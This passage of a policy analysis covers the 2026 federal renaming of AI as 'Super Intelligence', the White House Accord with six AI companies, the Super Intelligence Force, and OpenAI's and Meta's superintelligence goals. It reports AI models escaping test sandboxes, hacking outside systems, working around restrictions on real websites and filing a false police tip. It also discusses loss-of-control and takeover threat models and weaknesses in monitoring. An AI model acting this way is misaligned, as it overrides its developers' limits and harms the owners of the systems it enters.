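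The order also sets no deadline for agencies to finish switching terms. Inside the Suits points out that an agency therefore breaks no rule if its web page still refers to AI, and that the number of such pages measures how quickly agencies are switching rather than disobedience.

The order places no duty on companies, newspapers or private citizens, but Trump's public statements go much further. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the term "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" On 27 October he asked when *The Wall Street Journal* would adopt SI and promised that "in short order" the government would be "officially BANNING" the old term in relevant documents "and everything else". Inside the Suits notes that the post did not name any document that would impose such a ban. A social media post cannot create a legal duty for a newspaper, though it may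 well influence companies that want the government's goodwill.

### One definition for a spam filter and a superintelligence

The order defines SI as the technologies and systems that section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code calls "artificial intelligence". Congress enacted that section on 1 January 2021, according to the legislative history in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Trump's order of January 2025, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), used the same section to define AI. The official term "SI" therefore covers the same systems today as "AI" did in January 2025.

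The statute's test is whether a system has an objective, an output and an effect on some environment. The table applies this test to an ordinary spam filter and to a hypothetical AI that far outperforms all human experts in every field.

| Test | Spam filter | AI that outperforms all human experts |
|---|---|---|
| An objective people might set | Keep junk out of an inbox | Design a vaccine for a new virus |
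| Output | A prediction that a message is junk, and a decision to move it | A design, a testing plan and advice on production |
| Environment influenced | The inbox | Laboratories, factories and patients |
| AI under the statute? | Yes | Yes |
| SI under the order? | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence? | No | Yes |

The statute excludes some programs. It describes AI systems as using automated analysis to turn what they perceive into models, then using those models to produce options. This covers a spam filter that learned from millions of labelled messages, but arguably not one that only checks for words on a hand-written list.

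The definition, however, has no upper limit. A superintelligence would count as SI for the same reasons as the filter, with no further category to distinguish it. Even a system that had escaped human control would probably qualify, because the test concerns what a system can do with objectives that people give it, and such a system could presumably pursue them if it chose to.

The term SI would therefore cover any superintelligence, but almost nothing it covers today comes close to being superintelligent. This makes some short political statements hard to interpret.

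If an official writes that "SI must be promoted", the official sense of the term makes this a call to support AI in general, which might mean paying for software that schedules hospital appointments. Many people who fear superintelligence would not object to that. But a reader who knows the word from the research literature could take it as a national commitment to build a machine that people might not be able to control.

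The official meaning doesn't fully rule out that second reading, since superintelligence is a kind of SI. General statements usually allow exceptions (a government that promotes shipping isn't promoting piracy), but here readers have to guess whether superintelligence is one. This matters because, according to Mills, the order directs agencies to concentrate on expanding uses of SI that strengthen the economy and improve Americans' lives.

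"Superintelligence must be banned" has the opposite problem. The ban would affect no product now on sale if the word has its research meaning, but under the official meaning it would outlaw all AI, including spam filters. A court probably wouldn't read a carefully drafted bill that way, but someone could argue for that reading if the bill didn't define the term, and opponents could easily tell voters that it bans all AI. Someone who agreed with both sentences would also need to explain which SI should be promoted and which should not.

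"Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound the same in speech, and even careful writers have already merged them in print. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, includes a summary in which the order replaces AI with "superintelligence", written as one word. Giella also describes the order that way.

### The definition that was due on 28 November

The borrowed definition may be temporary. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days (until 28 November 2026) to submit proposed legislation defining SI. Dickey reports that the submission must also address possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes and any further executive action that may be appropriate.

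On 8 November, Inside the Suits still listed the proposal as due, and in early December Giella was still presenting the borrowed definition as official. Kratsios has to send the draft to the president, so he could meet the deadline without the text becoming public. The proposal has no legal force until Congress passes it.

Kratsios could propose keeping the present definition and changing only the name in the statute. Agencies and laws would then use the same term again, and the scope of federal programmes would not change. But the law would permanently use "Super Intelligence" for systems that are not superintelligent.

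A narrower definition, such as one limited to systems that outperform human experts, would match the name better. It would also undo much of the order, because most of what agencies now call SI would no longer qualify and would need another name, presumably "AI". If the narrower definition replaced the old one throughout federal law, it could shrink programmes that Congress created for all kinds of AI. Wiley lists laws that the change could affect, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, as well as the authorisations for AI standards and for research by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

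Congress could also keep both terms and define SI as a special class of AI. This option would help safety law most, because it would separate ordinary systems from exceptional ones. But Congress would have to decide how to identify the exceptional systems, which the order avoids doing. Wiley expects the administration's proposal to build on Kratsios's recent speech to the UN Security Council, in which he opposed new international governance structures that might constrain innovation. A definition designed to trigger new restrictions therefore seems unlikely.

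### How agencies have used the name

The White House began using the new term immediately, including for earlier policies. The fact sheet mentions a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the name became official, and refers to the previous administration's "SI policies". But it keeps the original title of "America's AI Action Plan", as Inside the Suits noticed.

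The order does not require anyone to rename older documents, so retitling the framework was a choice. The change makes the record harder to follow, because a reader who searches for the new title may not find the original. It also describes earlier officials as having had policies on "Super Intelligence", though they never called it that.

Websites changed more slowly. The page that carried the fact sheet still had "Lead the World in AI" in its menu. When Inside the Suits checked AI.gov on 2 October, "AI" appeared 45 times on the site and "Super Intelligence" did not appear. By 29 October the site's title was "SI.gov | America's Super Intelligence Initiatives", and "AI" no longer appeared on the page. The White House menu had changed to "Lead the World in SI", although one link labelled "AI.Gov" remained.

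Other agencies' web pages mix the old and new terms. The Department of Energy's *Super Intelligence* (2024) is a topic page first published almost two years before the order. Staff updated it on 8 October 2026 and gave it the new name, but the banner image still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its file name. Giella found that the State Department described Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times further down the same page.

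The old terms appear in some proper names. The Department of Energy announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects have "AI" in their titles. One is "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization", whose acronym, MAESTRO, relies on the "A" in "AI". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, says it is working to update its communications.

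Giella judges that officials have mostly complied, and the evidence supports this. The remaining lapses look like the ordinary inconsistency of a large bureaucracy, with little sign of organised resistance. Journalists and other outsiders have done the public checking, and they can count words on a website but cannot see whether officials' understanding of the technology has changed.

Several executives have adopted the name, although the order doesn't apply to them. Novaknown reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang promised to "get good at this" and called data centres "super intelligence factories". Elon Musk posted "No more AI / SI / It's better" beside the cover of Bostrom's book, in which "superintelligence" means something quite different. Musk later used the phrase "Super Intelligence (fka AI)", where "fka" means "formerly known as", which is closer to the order's definition.

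### What Trump means by the word

On 6 November, after the order, Trump wrote on Truth Social, "As President, I am 100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". Under the order's definition, this expresses support for AI in general, but in the research sense it would be an unconditional endorsement of building superintelligence. The post mentioned no bill, order or state, so it doesn't show which systems he had in mind.

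Two days later, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump said that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was "all in to SI, as I call it". Trump added that he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not put the country "in a deep second position". Accepting guardrails is hard to reconcile with being 100% in favour, unless the November post was about the technology as a whole and the interview about its most powerful forms.

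Trump's remark on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" and needed some care fits the order's definition even less well, because the definition includes spam filters and does not distinguish between levels of ability.

These remarks are brief and mostly improvised, so they are a poor basis for a theory of American policy. Commitments have to come from documents that state what agencies or companies must do. But using one official word for all AI makes it harder for a president to distinguish, as Trump seems to be trying to do, between AI the country should promote and AI it should be careful with.

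### California and Congress keep the old word

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded within a day with Executive Order N-10-26, signed on 30 September. It requires state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Giella describes this as a direct contradiction of Trump's order. The orders contradict each other on which term is right, but they don't conflict legally, because Trump's applies to federal agencies and Newsom's to California's.

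The different terms can confuse people who deal with both federal and state governments. Suppose a company sells the same document-sorting software to a federal agency and to California. The federal form asks for a list of the company's "SI systems", while the state form asks for its "AI systems". For now the correct answers are identical. But an employee who knows only the research meaning of superintelligence might write "none" on the federal form, leaving out every system the agency was asking about.

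Dickey expects organisations to face this problem in contracts, internal policies and the questionnaires they send to suppliers. State AI laws, the EU's AI Act and international standards all use the old term, so a company can't avoid the problem by switching entirely to SI. A simple remedy is to cite the statutory definition wherever "SI" appears, but this works only while the definitions stay the same.

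Congress may be a bigger obstacle to the new name than California. On 1 December Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that from next year Congress would not use SI for artificial intelligence. He made an exception for frontier models that have met, or come "close to", what he called "the high bar of super intelligence".

Lieu alone cannot guarantee what Congress will do, but his exception would reserve "super intelligence" for systems that merit the term, restoring the distinction that the order removed. It would also give the term a second official meaning, so it might refer to a handful of models in a committee report and to all AI in an agency's reply. "Close to" would need to be defined before it could serve as a legal test.

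### Whether a name changes people's judgements

Experiments suggest that people judge a technology partly by its name, so the renaming may matter.

Markus Langer and colleagues tested names for decision-making software in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022). In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, they varied the term for such systems, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The term affected how complex participants thought the systems were and how they evaluated them, including how much they trusted them. Langer and colleagues concluded that communicators could use terminology strategically to influence opinion, which is what critics accuse the White House of doing.

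Names also affect what people think a category contains. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and randomly assigned each of them one of four terms: AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. Respondents picked the technologies they thought used it. Most of those asked about AI chose virtual assistants and driverless cars, but most did not choose Google Search or Netflix recommendations. Public understanding of "AI" was already narrower than the legal definition. "Super Intelligence" probably widens that gap, because it brings even fewer everyday programs to mind.

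How people respond to a name can depend on their politics. The clearest evidence comes from a survey experiment on climate change, *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011), in which Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was real, using one term or the other. Among Republicans, 44% said yes to "global warming" and 60% to "climate change". Among Democrats, the figures were 87% and 86%.

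"Super Intelligence" could become divisive in a similar way, now that a Republican president has called people who use the old term the enemy and a Democratic governor has ordered his state to keep using it. Some people may then judge a proposal about SI partly by which side's term it uses. This is uncertain, however. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, responded to Trump's post by joking that "artificial intelligence" was historically a term for politicians.

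None of these experiments tested the term "Super Intelligence", and its effect is uncertain. A benefits officer who hears that a program is super-intelligent may check its output for mistakes less often, while a member of the public may become more frightened of it and demand stricter rules. People may also get used to the term, as they did with "smart" phones, and warnings about superintelligence could then start to sound like warnings about chatbots.

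Researchers could easily run a direct test by describing the same benefits program to two randomly chosen groups, calling it AI for one and SI for the other, and asking both how often a person should check its decisions.

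## The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, the day he renamed AI, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six AI companies. The accord is about controlling the companies' most capable models, and it commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and supervision by their boards. Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that now follows up on those promises.

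The White House Accord is the federal government's main attempt to oversee frontier AI under the SI name, and it relies on the companies to police themselves. They design their own controls and hire their own auditors. They face no penalty for breaking the agreement and have no deadline for completing an audit.

### The incidents behind the accord

Developers often test a new model in a closed computer environment, where it can attempt a hacking exercise, for example, without touching real systems. In 2026 models got out of such environments several times. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) states that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed that models had gone beyond their test environments.

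OpenAI's incidents compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and a range of institutions around the world. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, describes the incidents in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. OpenAI may have missed a chance to prevent them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report from the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

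More cases became public after the accord. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

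Companies can be slow to notice such behaviour. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

None of these models was superintelligent, and none of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. But the incidents fit one step in the argument for loss of control, because the models treated restrictions as obstacles to a task. They also give some support to the sceptics, who expect small failures to provoke a response before large ones happen, since a response came within months.

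### What the six companies signed

The accord fits on one page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it and gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The company leaders who signed were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Elon Musk, whose AI business is called xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceX in different reports.

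Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
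3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

This structure is reasonable. People who build a control can easily overlook its faults, so the second and third layers have someone else check it. The fourth lets bad news reach the board without depending on senior executives. If the report about OpenAI is right, that might have helped there.

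The weakness is that the checkers assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company plans to review one in every hundred test sessions for signs of hacking, and does so. Its auditor could truthfully report that the control is operating as intended, even though the reviews would miss most incidents. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could fix this problem, but they would still be writing the standards themselves.

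The accord's title is misleading about its scope. The four layers apply only to companies that train and deploy frontier models, a scope much narrower than the official meaning of "Super Intelligence" and broader than the research meaning. This scope is better for safety than either meaning, because it covers the most capable systems that exist. But the four layers include no test for which models count as frontier models.

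Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft says it is working towards its own superintelligence. AMD did not sign either, though Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker, attended the White House lunch that day. The accord does not apply to companies that stayed out, including foreign developers.

### What "morally binding" adds

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Courts can normally enforce a constitution, but Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

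A public promise can still matter. Journalists, customers and employees can hold a company to it, and a company that breaks a pledge it made beside the president may lose his goodwill. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might also be able to enforce the accord indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers and has done so when they broke public promises about privacy. But it would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the accord's term.

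The accord also says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but it doesn't commit anyone to propose or support legislation. The companies say they will keep their promises whether or not a law requires them to.

The signatories seem to disagree about how much they have achieved. Basu reports that Amodei, who has since called for binding legislation, described the accord as only "a start". David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu interprets as declaring the job done.

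### Who runs the Force

Trump announced the Force on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial regulator. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

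The members of the Super Intelligence Force have other full-time jobs in which they control agencies with money, expertise and legal powers, so companies have reason to respond to them. But they all answer to the president, and none works solely on frontier AI.

The Force has two aims that could conflict. Trump said it would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and would protect the interests of all Americans. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* the Force would assess the technology's risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation. The goal of preventing overregulation does not legally bar new rules, but it suggests that anyone who proposes a rule to the Force will have to show that it does not slow the industry too much, while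 those who oppose rules may not have to show that their approach is safe.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that this started a 120-day period in which the Force must work out how the government should handle AI. By that count, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

Two projects deal directly with the companies. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Michael is responsible for a reporting system that should warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.

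The reporting system addresses the clearest failure of 2026. The Force's first case involved a Claude model that had submitted visa applications during a test. In the week of the meeting, the Force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not say how many days would count as a delay or how they would respond to one. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, Stan adds, citing a White House account reported by Bloomberg. Several states, however, set legal deadlines for reporting incidents.

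A useful system would also need to cover incidents that a company considers harmless. The false police tip caused little damage, so a company that reported only serious harm could have left it out. But an early-warning system should catch such an incident, because a model did something nobody had asked for and nobody noticed for weeks.

At the same meeting the Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. The report will cover three areas:

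- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning uses that can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes;
- "model control and accountability".

### The Justice Department's separate guidance

On 3 December, the day the companies agreed their first deadlines with the Force, the Justice Department announced guidance on corporate compliance for SI. The department issued the guidance separately from the Force, none of whose four leaders works there. Federal prosecutors will use it to assess compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use SI, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Officials highlighted controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring of their effects and independent testing.

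Prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges and what settlement to accept. Poor controls can therefore lose a company money or damage its reputation, whereas the accord carries no such risk. However, prosecutors usually consider these controls only after they suspect a crime, so the guidance puts little pressure on other companies with weak controls.

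The guidance also applies to many more companies than the six that signed the accord, because any business with a spam filter officially uses SI. Prosecutors will presumably focus on more consequential systems.

Trump had earlier suggested a bigger role for the Department of Justice. Nguyen recalls that in September Trump said of the AI industry, "We're going to watch it closely through the Department of Justice." Nguyen sees the accord, which encourages companies to set their own standards, as a change of tone.

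### What the December deadlines allow anyone to check

The accord had no dates. On 3 December the six companies and the Force agreed on five dated commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The first two columns below give those commitments, and the others give an assessment of what someone with access to a company could confirm and what would remain unknown.

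| Deadline | Commitment | What someone could confirm | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team exists and has staff and a budget | Whether executives act on its warnings |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company has signed a contract | What the auditor may examine, and when it will finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap exists, and later whether the company kept to it | Whether the planned controls are good enough |
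| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Written standards exist | Whether they are demanding, and whether models meet them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and review compliance | The committee met | What it learned and what it did about it |

These are mostly commitments to set up oversight, so a company could meet all five without making any model safer. That is a normal way to begin, since someone has to hire an auditor before an audit can start. But news in January that companies met their deadlines will be little evidence of whether their models are under control.

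The board commitment is the weakest. A company only has to "aim" to hold the meeting, so it could cancel a planned meeting and still argue that it had kept its word.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. Auditors hired early could help improve the standards, but they would later have to judge their own work. Companies could avoid this by using separate firms for advice and auditing.

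The accord requires only the roadmap to be announced. The external auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the five commitments requires a company to publish them or send them to the Force. The public might therefore learn that an audit took place but not what it found. Some secrecy is justified, because a full description of a model's security flaws would help attackers. A company could still publish a summary giving the auditor's overall judgement, the number of serious problems and whether the company had fixed them.

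Missing a deadline carries no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The likely consequences are embarrassment and a difficult conversation with Clayton. That may be enough to get a team formed by December 31, because everyone will know if a company fails. It is less likely to ensure a good audit, because outsiders cannot see an audit's quality.

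Suppose another incident like those of 2026 occurs in February 2027, and a model under test breaks out and copies files from a hospital's computers. The first layer should detect it. If that layer fails, the internal team or the auditor may eventually find out why, and the board committee should then order a repair. The government may hear about the incident early if Michael's reporting system is running by then.

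The hospital has no role in this process. The accord directs companies to have processes for resolving problems promptly, but none of the four layers requires them to notify the people whose systems a model entered. Police in Philadelphia complained about this kind of delay.

### Which routes to catastrophe are missing

The accord and the commissioned report name areas of risk, which can be compared with the routes to catastrophe that researchers have described.

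| Route to catastrophe | Accord's controls | Commissioned risk report |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI for major cyberattacks | Named | Named |
| People using AI to make biological weapons | Named | Named |
| Misaligned AI escaping human control | Partly, through alignment monitoring and the rule against unintended hacking | Probably, under "model control and accountability" |
| Recursive self-improvement outpacing oversight | Not named | Not named |
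| A small group using AI to seize power | Not named | Not named |
| People gradually losing influence as AI takes over decisions | Not named | Not named |

Coverage is best for misuse, where governments also have the most experience. Loss of control gets more attention than one might expect from an administration so wary of regulation. The accord explicitly asks companies to monitor alignment, and "model control" could include whether people can still correct or shut down a system. It could also mean something much narrower, such as which employee is responsible for an AI agent's mistakes. The science advisers will decide how broadly to interpret the term.

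Recursive self-improvement is the most surprising omission. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed basing policy on three abilities, and fully autonomous AI research is the only one missing from both the accord and the report's three areas. Nguyen expects AI companies to measure it if they are left to set their own standards, and the accord's open-ended list of areas allows them to. But a company with a lead in automated research has a commercial reason not to disclose it, so voluntary disclosure is poorly suited to this subject.

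The two routes at the bottom of the table are harder to fit into a system of company audits. The accord's controls check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so they offer no protection if the developer, or a government using the model, intends to take power illegally. An auditor would have to ask who is allowed to instruct the model and whether anyone could secretly make it loyal to them. The Force reports to the president, so it is badly placed to supervise the government's own conduct.

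Gradual disempowerment would not show up in any single company's audit, because it could happen while every control worked perfectly. None of the risk report's headings cover the problem, but the Force plans to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, who may raise it.

Another gap concerns models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Nguyen lists the safety of such models among five problems that the Force must solve. A company can monitor a model that runs on its own computers, but after it releases the weights, it cannot see how people use them or take them back. Checks before release matter most for these models, because a board committee that meets a month later cannot undo a bad release.

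### The case for self-regulation

The best argument for the accord is speed. The companies accepted four layers of oversight in one afternoon and had dates for the first steps just over two months later. Congress rarely moves that fast, and a statute with the right controls for the models of 2026 might be out of date before it took effect.

The companies also know the most about how their models work and fail. A new regulator would have to hire people from those companies or learn from them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg defended the layers of auditing and controls as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. If companies try several approaches to auditing, lawmakers can later require the ones that worked.

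Nguyen thinks self-regulation can be effective, but only with government involvement. Nguyen expects Clayton to let the companies form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and applies rules for its own members. The model would be the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Clayton oversaw FINRA when he was at the SEC.

The accord has no equivalent to FINRA's power to fine brokers or expel them from the industry, or to the federal agency that supervises FINRA. Nguyen attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and an independent board that includes directors who represent the public. An AI body of six competitors with similar interests would find it harder to persuade people that it was impartial.

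Nguyen therefore proposes adding members from hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public interest groups. A national laboratory or similar research centre would help decide which dangers to measure, and civil society groups would nominate an organisation to speak for the public. If the companies rejected their advice, these groups could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer. Allied bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute would also have a forum. These changes would make it harder for the companies to define safety to suit themselves, but would not settle who could punish a member that ignored the rules.

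### The case against it

Critics object first to the idea that morality can substitute for law. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), *Newsweek* argued that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms. Basu summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" and noted that this was Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

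The first objection is a little unfair to the people involved, some of whom have asked for stricter rules, but it is stronger as a point about incentives. A careful audit costs money, takes up researchers' time and may delay a product while a competitor releases one. Even a well-meaning executive will find that hard to accept if nobody can make competitors do the same. The reported warnings at OpenAI suggest that companies don't always act on problems they know about.

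The lack of a deadline for finished audits may turn out to be the most serious flaw, because the Force will probably have to advise Trump on whether self-regulation is enough before any external auditor has finished checking whether it works. Companies must hire auditors by 31 December, have minimum standards by 31 January and aim to hold a board meeting by the same date. The Force's 120 days end on 12 February. An auditor hired at the deadline would have had about six weeks by then, less than two of them with the minimum standards in place, to examine some of the most complicated software in the world.

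## Superintelligence as a company goal: OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft

The White House Accord concerns the models that AI companies train today. Two of its signatories, OpenAI and Meta, also intend to build superintelligence, and so does Microsoft, which did not sign. A company that announces this goal can define "superintelligence" as it likes, change the definition later and drop any promise it made about the goal, usually without breaking a law.

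OpenAI promises to control superintelligence, Meta wants to give everyone their own, and Microsoft wants to build one with limits. Only Microsoft's approach would change the design of the system itself, and the result would be the least like superintelligence as researchers define it.

### OpenAI's promises from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI's record on superintelligence starts before the company did. In early 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He did not expect the machine to hate people. It might simply need resources that people were using, much as people who wash their hands kill bacteria without bearing them any malice. Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his readers,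 so he presumably had a similar machine in mind. In a second post he called on governments to regulate its development. (A footnote explains that he avoided the word "artificial" because it suggested something "not real or not very good", which was Trump's complaint eleven years later.)

Altman co-founded OpenAI that December. In May 2023, he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the company's first detailed plan for superintelligence. They defined superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

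They proposed that the leading developers either join a project run by major governments or agree to limit how much AI's abilities could grow each year. They also wanted an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect and audit every project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could restrict how developers deployed their systems. Less capable models would need no licences or audits.

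These proposals mostly assigned duties to governments and the industry as a whole. Neither the proposed authority nor the proposed limit on growth existed in November 2026, when Altman and Brockman again proposed that companies agree on limits.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than they are, a promise it could keep without outside help. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company admitted that it had no way to steer a superintelligence or stop it "going rogue", and warned that the technology could lead to human extinction. Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead the team, which aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work.

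The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge scale to align stronger systems. To make the first such AI trustworthy, the team would use AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them.

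The promised 20% covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had 100 units then and 1,000 units four years later, the promised 20 units would be 2% of the later total.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never gave it the promised computing power. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team days later, less than a year into the four-year plan. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Longterm Wiki). OpenAI reassigned the team's members and continued alignment research, and the original pledge arguably covered work by other teams too. But the announcement gave outsiders no way to check how much computing power went to the problem, so the public learned of the reported shortfall only because insiders talked to a reporter.

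Altman's public writing was meanwhile becoming more optimistic. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days (!)" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and four thousand is September 2035. In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it, at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word".

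In *The Gentle Singularity*, which followed in June, Altman called OpenAI a superintelligence research company and wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his claim that ChatGPT was in some respects "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived". This again blurs the meaning of "superintelligence", since a pocket calculator also outperforms every human in one respect. Altman kept a safety condition, which was to solve the alignment problem before making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

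In *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, OpenAI described the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. It said the whole field might need to slow down as AI approached recursive self-improvement, and that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to "robustly align and control" it.

That principle is clear, but it covers only deployment. Developers were still testing some of the models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, and a superintelligence at the same stage could do far more damage. OpenAI also didn't say who would decide whether a system was under control, which leaves the decision to the company that wants to release it. In 2023, OpenAI had wanted an international authority to have the power to restrict deployment.

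### Meta's "personal superintelligence"

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took up the subject later and with less alarm. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, he wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He said Meta would give everyone a personal superintelligence to help them achieve their goals, make things and be better friends. He contrasted this plan with that of unnamed rivals, who he said wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a "dole".

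The letter's one safety commitment was to be "rigorous" about risks and careful about which models to release openly. This was a retreat from a year earlier, when Zuckerberg had called open-source AI necessary for a positive future, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. However, he had also said that a big change in AI's abilities might make openness unsafe.

It is hard to tell how capable Meta's superintelligence would be. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg predicted that people would soon use "superintelligence beyond human capacity" to discover new things. But several of his examples are modest, such as his own agent watching him exercise and planning recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends. In January he had told investors that 2026 would be a big year for "delivering personal superintelligence", which makes it sound like a product scheduled for release.

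The essay's argument about safety is more serious. Zuckerberg argues that people disagree about what makes a good life, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent towards everyone. He would rather rely on a balance of power. Khaosod English's *What did Mark Zuckerberg said in his 6,500-word AI manifesto?* (2026) describes his example of a courtroom, where a person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an enormous advantage over an opponent without one, but not if both sides had one.

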